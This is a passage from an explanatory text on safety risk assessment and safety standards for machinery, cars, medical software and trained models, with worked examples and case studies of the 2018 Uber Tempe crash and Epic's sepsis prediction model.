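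Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked how much this matters in practice, using Canadian data on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Rarer infections tended to be more severe (correlation −0.81), but the matrix still put the low and medium groups in the right order. It got the order wrong only after they added four artificial hazards generated from a curve fitted to the real data. But their low category contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. They concluded that organisations should keep the matrix but use it only to inform decisions.

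The usual defence of risk matrices is that they quickly direct attention to the most significant risks, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for this reason. That defence is reasonable for a meeting that has to sort fifty hazards in an afternoon, but weaker when people use a finished matrix to tell others about risk. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix did not always work better than a paragraph of text. The Winton Centre's summary of this research, *The Risk Matrix*, reports that people who used a standard matrix got only 7 of 18 comparisons right.

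One cause is that the steps on the axes look equal even though each may represent a fivefold increase. Labelling them 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped. Krisper would rather abandon matrices and estimate ranges of probability and loss. That approach is better if the team has data to base the ranges on.

### Choosing the limit of acceptable risk

In Britain, the main standard for how much risk is acceptable comes from a 1949 court case, not from a matrix or a calculation. The case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, concerned a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to do what was "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal held that this meant weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. An owner could leave the risk in place only if these were grossly disproportionate to the benefit of removing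 it. Safety engineers call this principle ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

British regulators later set approximate limits on where the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test applies. They generally treat a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it. Below about 1 in a million, they ask for little further work. The ALARP test applies between those limits.

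Suppose a guard on a machine would reduce the yearly risk of death for each of ten operators from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.00015 × 10 × 20 = 0.03 deaths. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £60,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the guard if it cost £100,000. Under ALARP the employer should probably still buy it, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. If the guard cost £1 million, the employer could refuse. The law sets no exact multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

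Railway engineers have used two other principles. The French one requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, which gives a clear target but doesn't help with a product that has no predecessor. The German one starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a new technical system to add no more than about a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. This limit is fixed, whereas under ALARP a previously acceptable risk may become unacceptable when a safeguard gets cheaper.

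Limits also depend on the setting. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes, for example, that an aircraft's tolerable risk differs between commercial and military use, and warns that too strict a limit can hold back innovation. People choose the limit, and their choice largely determines the resulting grades.

### Safety integrity levels for machinery and plant

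IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, first appeared in full between 1998 and 2000, and a second edition followed in 2010. It assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each safety function, a specific action that keeps equipment safe, such as closing a valve when the pressure rises.

Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once every 10 years without protection, and its owner will accept one burst in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act, a probability of 0.0005, which falls within SIL 3.

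The standard has one scale for functions that rarely have to act, no more than about once a year, and another for functions that act often or continuously, such as speed control. The table also shows one of the software requirements, the test coverage that the second edition "highly recommends" at each level.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Tests should cover |
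|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | every routine in the program |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | every statement |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | every branch |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | every condition, shown to affect the outcome on its own |

As examples, the National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls, though aviation has its own set of levels.

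For hardware, the maker has to calculate failure rates and, at higher levels, usually needs redundant components. For software, the standard lists dozens of techniques and marks how strongly it recommends each one at each level. Formal methods, for example, use mathematics to specify a program precisely. The standard highly recommends them at SIL 4 but makes no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1. A maker that skips a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. At SIL 1 it can be another person in the same company, but at SIL 4 it must be a separate organisation.

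Software takes the safety level of the function it serves. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, note that if engineers cannot separate the critical part of a program from the rest, the whole program gets the higher level. This gives engineers a strong incentive to keep critical code, such as the code that closes a valve, small and separate from other code, such as the code that draws graphs.

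### Automotive levels

Car makers adapted this approach in ISO 26262, published in 2011. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers rate each dangerous malfunction in each driving situation on three scales:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E1 (a situation most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (one that occurs on almost every drive);
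- controllability, from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

The standard gives the result in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three numbers.

| Total | Level | Target for random hardware failures, per hour | Tests of software units should cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM | none | whatever ordinary quality management requires |
| 7 | A | none | every statement |
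| 8 | B | below 10⁻⁷, recommended | every branch |
| 9 | C | below 10⁻⁷ | every branch |
| 10 | D | below 10⁻⁸ | every condition, shown to affect the outcome on its own |

For example, an automatic emergency braking system might brake hard for no reason on a motorway with another car close behind. The collision could kill someone (S3), that traffic situation arises on most drives (E4), and neither driver can do much to avoid the crash (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so the function needs ASIL D. If the engineers limit how long the system can brake, so that a false alarm causes severe but survivable injuries, severity falls to S2 and the level to ASIL C. The opposite malfunction, failing to brake for an obstacle, is rated separately. Its level may be lower, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road and can still brake.

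A small change in a rating can save a lot of money. According to Krisper, dropping from D to C can halve the development effort, and exposure is especially open to argument. The standard's examples describe E2 as a few times a year and E3 as once a month or more, so a situation that occurs six times a year fits neither well. Engineers may rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of driving time. A car may follow closely on almost every motorway trip, which gives E4, but for only 5% of the time, which gives E3 and a lower level. A reviewer should ask which measure the team used and whether it chose before or after seeing the result.

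Makers can also divide a requirement between components. For example, two independent channels at level B can together meet a level D requirement. This uses the same logic as the AND gate in the fault tree, and that logic fails if the two channels share a fault.

### Medical software classes

IEC 62304, published in 2006, covers the software in medical devices and uses three classes. Its original version asked only about severity:

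| Class | Worst result of a software failure | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | no injury or damage to health | plan the work, write down requirements, control versions, handle reported problems |
| B | an injury that is not serious | also document the architecture, and test the units and how they work together |
| C | death or serious injury | also document the detailed design of every unit, and verify it |

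The 2006 text deliberately left probability out of the classification and required makers to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail. A maker could lower the class by adding hardware, such as a mechanical limit on a pump's flow, that made the remaining risk acceptable. A 2015 amendment let makers also count safeguards outside the device, including hospital procedures, and extended the system testing requirement to class A.

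A safeguard can justify a lower class only if it acts in time to prevent the injury in question. If the harm from the X-ray software comes from a delay, its maker can't justify a lower class on the ground that a radiologist eventually reads every image, because a reading in the afternoon doesn't undo the harm.

### Why testing cannot prove the strictest levels

IEC 62304 assumes that software will fail, so it avoids a problem that the other two standards face. A level such as "fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour" is a claim about frequency, and the strictest levels would take far too long to check in the obvious way, by running the system and counting the failures.

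If a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, independently of the other hours, the chance that it survives *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*np*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate *p* would have survived it only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−*np*) = 0.05 gives

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*.

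This is the rule of three, which also explains why 300 trains passing a signal without a collision cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 100. For 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, *n* is 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years without a failure. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables give a multiplier of 4.6 for 99% confidence, which lengthens the test to more than 52,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the 34,000 years to about three and a half. But a single failure would make the test longer, and if the engineers fix the fault, they have a new program and must start the test again.

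Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to find and fix bugs, then project the falling failure rate into the future. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, engineers would have to find a last bug that takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to appear. The second is to run several versions of the program and combine their outputs by voting. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny number, but the result is valid only if the versions fail independently, and proving that takes just as long. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure.

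Testing can demonstrate lower levels. SIL 1 for a continuous function requires 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred machines can accumulate in about four months. Functions that rarely act are easier to test. For them, even SIL 4, a failure probability below 0.0001 per demand, requires only 30,000 demands without a failure. Engineers may be able to run that many if each test is short and they can simulate it realistically.

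All these figures are valid only if the test matches the way people will use the product. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, and that somebody must have noticed every failure. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode in the software. If that combination never occurred in the old installation but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite millions of faultless hours in the old one. In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

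### Grading the work instead of the result

The standards treat hardware and software differently. Components wear out, and engineers can estimate how often from large numbers of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are in the program from the start and cause a failure whenever it receives an input that triggers them, so a new program has no failure history. The standards could not require proof of a failure rate, so they required stricter specifications, more thorough tests and more independent reviewers at each higher level. The American defence department made a similar choice in 2012, when *MIL-STD-882E* added software safety practices. That standard sets the amount of work by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has over the hazard, instead of by an estimated probability of failure.

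Under IEC 61508, a safety function gets a numerical reliability target, and its software must logically meet some share of that target. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software does. They know of very few cases in which a maker has demonstrated this to an assessor's satisfaction, and think it should be routine. Ladkin (2005) had gone further and recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science supports only fairly modest claims.

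There are good reasons for the substitution. Testing every branch finds mistakes that a shorter test misses, and an independent reviewer has less reason to overlook them. Aviation, which also grades software by the rigour of its development, has a good safety record. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022, at which someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. But that record also reflects pilots, maintenance, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation, so we can't conclude from it that moving from one software level to the next cuts failures tenfold, as the table of safety integrity levels implies. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show which development method works best at such low failure rates.

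Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to require it. A maker that can measure reliability but only follows the standard may miss a practicable way to reduce risk, and so fall short of ALARP. A plan should therefore require both the development work and a statistical test for functions that are at the lower levels or that rarely have to act. At the strictest levels, the maker can report how carefully it built the software and how long the software has run without failure, but it cannot honestly claim to have proved a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour.

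## The plan becomes a required document with named people, 2000 to 2019

Safety levels determine how much work a maker must do, but not who does it or who may stop a release when the work goes badly. Makers of medical devices got a general answer in 2000, when ISO published the first edition of ISO 14971. According to the testing company UL, it grew out of a 1997 European standard, EN 1441, and a first international version from 1998. Those two covered only risk analysis, in which a maker identifies hazards and estimates risks. The 2000 edition added the decisions that follow from the analysis and required the maker to plan the whole process in writing.

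The 2007 edition required the plan to also cover collecting information after a product's release. In 2019 ISO added a method for judging the overall residual risk, meaning all of a product's remaining risks taken together. It also redefined the last check before sale as the maker's review of whether it has carried out the plan. The standard is voluntary, but Salisbury notes that the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a documented risk management plan, so a company that sells devices in the EU has to write one.

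Salisbury also warns makers that a failure mode and effects analysis does not satisfy ISO 14971 on its own. The analysis starts from defects, so it can miss harm from a device that works as intended. It also includes a detection rating, which ISO 14971 leaves out.

### The seven required entries

The 2019 edition requires a plan to cover seven items. The companion guide, ISO/TR 24971, explains them (ISO, 2020). For each item, the table gives a poor entry and a usable one for the X-ray software that looks for collapsed lungs. All the numbers are invented.

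| Item | Poor entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and life-cycle phases | "This plan covers the X-ray software." | Version 3, for adults X-rayed standing up, from design to withdrawal. Portable machines are excluded. |
| Responsibilities and authorities | "The quality department is responsible for safety." | The lead engineer runs the analysis. Dr Shah approves each risk decision and can stop a release. |
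| Review of the risk work | "We will hold regular reviews." | A review before each release, with an engineer, a radiologist and someone from outside the project. No release while an action is open. |
| Acceptability criteria | "Risks will be as low as possible." | At most one serious injury per 10,000 images from any one hazard, and a separate rule for faults of unknown probability. |
| Overall residual risk | "Acceptable if each risk is acceptable." | Add up the expected injuries and compare the total with injuries in hospitals that do not use the software. |
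| Verification | "We will test all safeguards." | Confirm that the released version sends the unread-image alert, then measure whether radiologists open images sooner. |
| Information after release | "We will monitor complaints." | Each month, count how many confirmed collapsed lungs the software missed. Investigate if the count passes a stated limit. |

Much of a plan can consist of references to other documents. OpenRegulatory's free *Risk Management Plan* template, for instance, refers to the company's software development procedure for a description of the risk work. ISO permits this but expects the plan itself to state any device-specific monitoring requirements, so a plan that would fit any product is probably missing them.

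The scope has to show which phases of the product's life each part of the plan covers. For software that changes every few months, the maker should also state which changes require a new analysis. Otherwise, the maker can release a retrained model under a plan written for the previous version.

Makers regularly misunderstand the plan's entry on responsibilities and authorities, according to the consultancy Johner Institute. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, while authority is the power to approve or refuse. An engineer responsible for safety also needs the authority to delay a release. Under ISO's guidance, the plan can assign responsibility to a job title or department, but it has to identify the individuals who hold authority.

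Acceptability criteria are hardest to write for harms whose probability nobody can estimate. ISO includes many software faults among these, because experts have not agreed on how to estimate how often they will occur. The criteria may then depend on severity alone. Taken literally, this is not much help, because a maker that rejected every product with a potentially fatal fault could sell very few products.

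One way out is to limit the damage a fault could do if it did occur. Suppose an update silently switches off the flags at a hospital that takes 300 chest X-rays a day. If 2% show a collapsed lung, a quarter of those wait for hours and one delayed patient in ten is injured, the hospital should expect

300 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.15 injuries a day, or about one a week.

Under the plan, the maker could accept this fault only if an automatic check would reveal it within a day. The maker can apply this rule without guessing how often updates go wrong.

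The entry on overall residual risk covers how small risks add up. Twelve hazards might each injure one patient per 20,000 images, within the limit of one per 10,000, but together injure six per 10,000. ISO therefore allows the criterion for the total to differ from the criterion for each risk, and suggests data on similar products as one basis for the judgement. The maker should choose the comparison before its trial results arrive, for the same reason it sets the other criteria early.

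Verification means checking both that the safeguard is in the product and that it reduces the risk. An alert that is in the product can still fail to reduce the risk if radiologists dismiss it without looking.

ISO asks makers to seek out feedback after release as well as receive it, and to continue after they have sold the last device. Complaints alone would miss a lot, because hospital staff report so few harmful events. A random sample isn't much better, because 200 images would contain only about four collapsed lungs. The maker could instead ask the hospital for every collapsed lung that its radiologists confirmed in a month, about 180 at the rates above. If the software still misses one in five, it should miss about 36, and chance alone would push the count above 50 in fewer than one month in a hundred. A limit of 50 misses a month would therefore be reasonable.

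### Who sets the limits and who checks the work

ISO 14971 makes top management responsible for the policy from which each product's criteria follow. The policy covers matters such as the applicable law, the state of the art and the known concerns of patients and doctors. ISO involves top management because only people at that level can assign authority, set priorities and provide money and staff. This also prevents a project manager who is running late from relaxing the criteria. Top management must also review at planned intervals whether the process still works, and ISO suggests including the criteria in that review.

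Competent staff then do the analysis. ISO's list of them is long because no one person knows enough. The engineer knows how the model fails, a radiologist knows how long a patient with a collapsed lung can safely wait, and service staff know how hospitals install the software in practice. The list has no specialist in machine learning, a gap that later guidance addresses. It includes a "risk management owner", who is an expert in the overall process and is easily confused with the owner of a single risk.

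The weakest part of this arrangement is the review. ISO says reviewers should have expertise in the area they approve, but its advice on choosing them doesn't mention independence. For many years, American regulators went further by requiring every formal design review to include someone not directly responsible for the stage under review. A plan should include this requirement even where the law doesn't, because people who have spent a year on a safeguard have trouble noticing that it doesn't work.

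### ISO 31000 and the risk owner

ISO 31000, first published in 2009, drew heavily on an Australian and New Zealand standard and is meant for any organisation and any kind of risk. Its process begins with defining the organisation's aims, its circumstances and its criteria for judging risk. Staff then identify risks, analyse them, compare them with the criteria and decide how to treat them. Throughout, they consult the people affected and keep checking whether earlier conclusions still hold. The 2018 edition is shorter and adds recording and reporting as a separate part of the process.

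Most of this will be familiar to a device maker, but ISO 31000 usefully adds the risk owner. The 2009 edition defined the term. The 2018 edition dropped the formal definition, but under it top management should still identify risk owners. ISO 14971 assigns named people to activities and approvals, many of which end when the product goes on sale, whereas a risk owner remains responsible for the risk after that.

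The person accountable for a risk does not always have the authority to control it. For example, radiologists may neglect images the system hasn't flagged. The supplier can redesign the queue and the head of radiology can change the hospital's night rota, but neither can do the other's part. If the register names only the supplier's engineer for this risk, that person is accountable for staffing they can't control. Two entries are better, one for the design and one for staffing, with a named senior person who decides when the two owners disagree.

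Companies cannot be certified to ISO 31000. An auditor needs requirements to check, which ISO standards such as ISO 14971 express with the word "shall". ISO 31000 consists of guidelines that use "should", and ISO did not intend it for certification. Training firms sell certificates to individuals who pass a course on it, but these are not evidence about a supplier's product. Because ISO 31000 has no requirements, a bank and a hospital can both use it, but either can also claim to follow it while doing very little.

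### Three lines and the dilution of responsibility

Large organisations often arrange these roles in three lines, a model that spread through banking and that the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in a 2013 position paper. The first line is the people who run the activity and manage its risks, such as the team that builds the X-ray software. The second is specialists who set rules, advise and challenge the first, such as a safety department. The third is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company had no dedicated safety manager, an important part of the second line.

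Critics object that the model spreads responsibility too thinly. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security, with blurred responsibilities and risk staff who lacked the standing to challenge the people making the money. Extra checks can make things worse if each checker relies on the others. One careful checker who catches 90% of errors lets one in ten through. Three such checkers, working independently, let through one in 1,000 (0.1³). But if each relaxes because the other two are there, and catches only half, one error in eight gets through (0.5³), more than one careful checker would miss.

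Defenders reply that the model was meant to leave all responsibility for a risk with the first line, and to make the other lines responsible for the quality of the challenge and of the audit. The institute's 2020 revision dropped the word "defence" from the model's name and put more weight on the duties of the board. In 2016, British regulators began to hold named senior bankers personally accountable for their areas.

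The reply is right about the design, but the commission was describing what happened in practice, and the evidence on both sides comes largely from inquiries into failures. Much seems to depend on whether one person in the first line owns each risk and whether the second line can stop a release, and a plan can settle both. A company of ten people can't staff three lines, but it can still name an owner for each risk and pay an outsider to check the work.

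### Two safety officers for one product

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has turned some of these roles into named posts. Its standard DCB0129 applies to suppliers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Both date from 2009. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018, when they began to cover medical devices. The X-ray software would therefore need to meet DCB0129 as well as ISO 14971.

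The supplier and the hospital each appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional with knowledge of risk management. The officer reviews the risks and signs off the product as safe to use. Each side also keeps a hazard log, which lists every known hazard, its causes, its possible effect on patients, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

Each side uses this work to build a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that the idea comes from the nuclear industry, and contrasts it with assuming that a product is safe because it complies with technical standards. A good safety case for the X-ray software would therefore need more than certificates of compliance. It would include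 test results for each type of image and measurements of how quickly radiologists read unflagged images, to support a claim that missed collapsed lungs injure no more than one patient per 10,000 images.

The supplier can't provide that last piece of evidence for every hospital. Its hazard log might list "a radiologist reads every image within an hour" as a safeguard, and the hospital's officer has to check whether that holds for images taken at three in the morning. If it doesn't, the hospital lacks that safeguard, and the officer has to find another or justify refusing the product. So a supplier can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to write its own.

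NHS guidance advises organisations not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards, but most seem to have adopted such technology anyway. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 178 reported a total of 14,747 products in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among the products for which organisations gave details, 17.3% had safety case reports from both supplier and user, and about 70% had neither.

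These figures measure documentation rather than harm, and the organisations probably did not all count the same things. One trust reported 1,115 products, while three trusts reported only three each, which is implausibly few for a modern hospital. The official definition covers almost any product that provides electronic information for care, but later guidance limits it to products that influence direct care in near real time. A trust that used the broad definition would list more software without a safety case. Even so, the typical organisation had full documentation for only about a quarter of its products, and this result changed little when Oskrochi and colleagues excluded the extreme cases.

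BMJ Group's follow-up analysis, *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, suggests that a shortage of safety officers is one reason. Organisations had, on average, the equivalent of one full-time safety officer, and NHS trusts had 1.3. The first study found an average of 107 products per trust, so each full-time post would have to cover about 80. The real capacity is probably lower, because officers usually do this work alongside another job. In 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who has the authority to stop a deployment but little time to examine one. The analysis also cites poor understanding of the standards, weak governance and ineffective checks as causes, and recommends that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, enforce the standards.

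NHS organisations are still required only to "have regard to" the 2018 versions of the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. Since July 2025 the law has provided for a duty to comply with information standards, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards.

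NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, partly because of AI, according to Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). It held 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which wanted the standards to stay mandatory and found that they did not deal adequately with AI. In a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether to keep the safety officer, whether lower-risk products should face fewer requirements, and whether experienced people without a professional registration should be able to become safety officers. Allowing this would help with the shortage, but someone without clinical training may find it harder to judge how much harm a delayed diagnosis would do. NHS England has promised to report on the responses and explain how it proposes to revise the standards.

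## Trained models meet situations nobody had planned for, 2016 to 2022

A safety officer can sign off only on hazards that someone has listed. Two cases showed how much such a list could leave out for products built on trained models. In one, a test car killed a pedestrian on a route that its company's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. In the other, a university team checked a sepsis warning tool that hundreds of American hospitals were already using and found it far less accurate than its developer had reported.

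### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

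| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle, not in the car's path | continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | an unknown object, standing still | no change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | by turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or driving along the next lane | no change |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | a bicycle, first still, then riding along the next lane | no change |
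| 1.5 | an unknown object, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | a bicycle, directly ahead | registered an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | a bicycle, directly ahead | sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | the operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's path from the object's type and previous positions. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, its designers had given it no way to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross. It could have predicted a crossing only from a series of consistent observations.

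The braking rules made things worse. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second before any hard braking. After that, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. When the software registered the emergency, Herzberg was about 22 metres away, and the car needed about 27 metres to stop at the strongest braking the software allowed. Since the car could no longer avoid her, the software did not brake hard. A human driver would have braked anyway, because people are more likely to survive a slower impact.

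No sensor or system reported a failure during the trip. Some people at Uber already knew that the cars could meet pedestrians in the middle of the road. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies. But the company had no formal safety plan, and nobody was responsible for turning what the trainers knew into a software requirement. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

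Uber had also removed two safeguards. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

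The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The board found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light oversight of testing.

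Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to account for jaywalkers, and to brake even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also left Volvo's braking switched on and put a second operator back in the car. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the board that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is good evidence that Uber fixed this problem, but weak evidence that the software would handle situations its engineers had not yet met.

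### Stating where a product is meant to work

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation introduced the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a developer designs an automated car to drive. The department said developers should state the speeds, roads, area, weather and other surrounding conditions. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped routes on ordinary roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow.

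The crash happened well inside that domain, on a dry, lit road. The domain described the road and the weather but not what people might do there, so it did not show that the software had trouble with jaywalkers. A useful domain has to include the behaviour of the people the product will encounter.

The plan must also settle who enforces each limit. Uber's software refused to start anywhere except on a mapped route, but the company relied on operators to stop in bad weather. The makers of the X-ray software could divide the work like this:

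| Limit | Who enforces it | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults only | the software, from the age in the image file | the queue shows "not analysed" |
| Patient standing | the software, if the radiographer has entered the position | "not analysed", also when the entry is blank |
| Tested X-ray machines only | the hospital's safety officer, before anyone connects a new machine | the hospital asks the maker for test results first |

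Without the "not analysed" message, a radiologist could not tell an image that the software had checked from one that it had skipped.

### A sepsis model that did worse in use

Clearly defining where a product should be used does little good if the product works poorly there. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that uses data in a patient's record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital.

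The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
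|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they ignored every repeat alert.

Much of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment staff intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise, and when. It also used antibiotic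 orders as an input, which can raise the score of a patient whom a doctor is already treating. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but its figures measured how well the model matched doctors' own recognition of sepsis, which is of little use to a ward.

Epic objected that the team had set the alert threshold too low, which produces more false alarms. It also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that linked the tool to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation. The objection about the threshold is weak, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds the tool already missed. A reduction in deaths would matter more, since the tool is meant to save lives, but a link of this kind doesn't show that the tool caused it.

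Other hospitals got very different results. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside checks of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught about 15% of cases within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments. The typical alert came at the same time as the onset of sepsis.

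Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the old version on the same patients, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many more cases or get far too many alerts.

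These results also leave out some of the fastest cases. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. In effect, that first hour lies outside the model's domain, and doctors need to know this. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the model's first version.

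### Known and unknown, harmless and hazardous

Uber's sensors worked, and Epic's model did roughly what its developer had trained it to do. ISO 26262 is of limited help when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in a preliminary version in 2019 and in full in 2022, covers the hazards that remain in road vehicles when everything works as designed. These hazards arise when the design is inadequate for a situation or when people misuse the vehicle in a way the maker could have foreseen.

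The standard sorts situations into four areas. For the X-ray software they might contain:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | an adult standing at a tested machine | a patient lying flat, for whom tests show many more misses |
| Unknown | a new kind of pacemaker that happens not to affect the score | a chest drain that affects the score without anyone having noticed |

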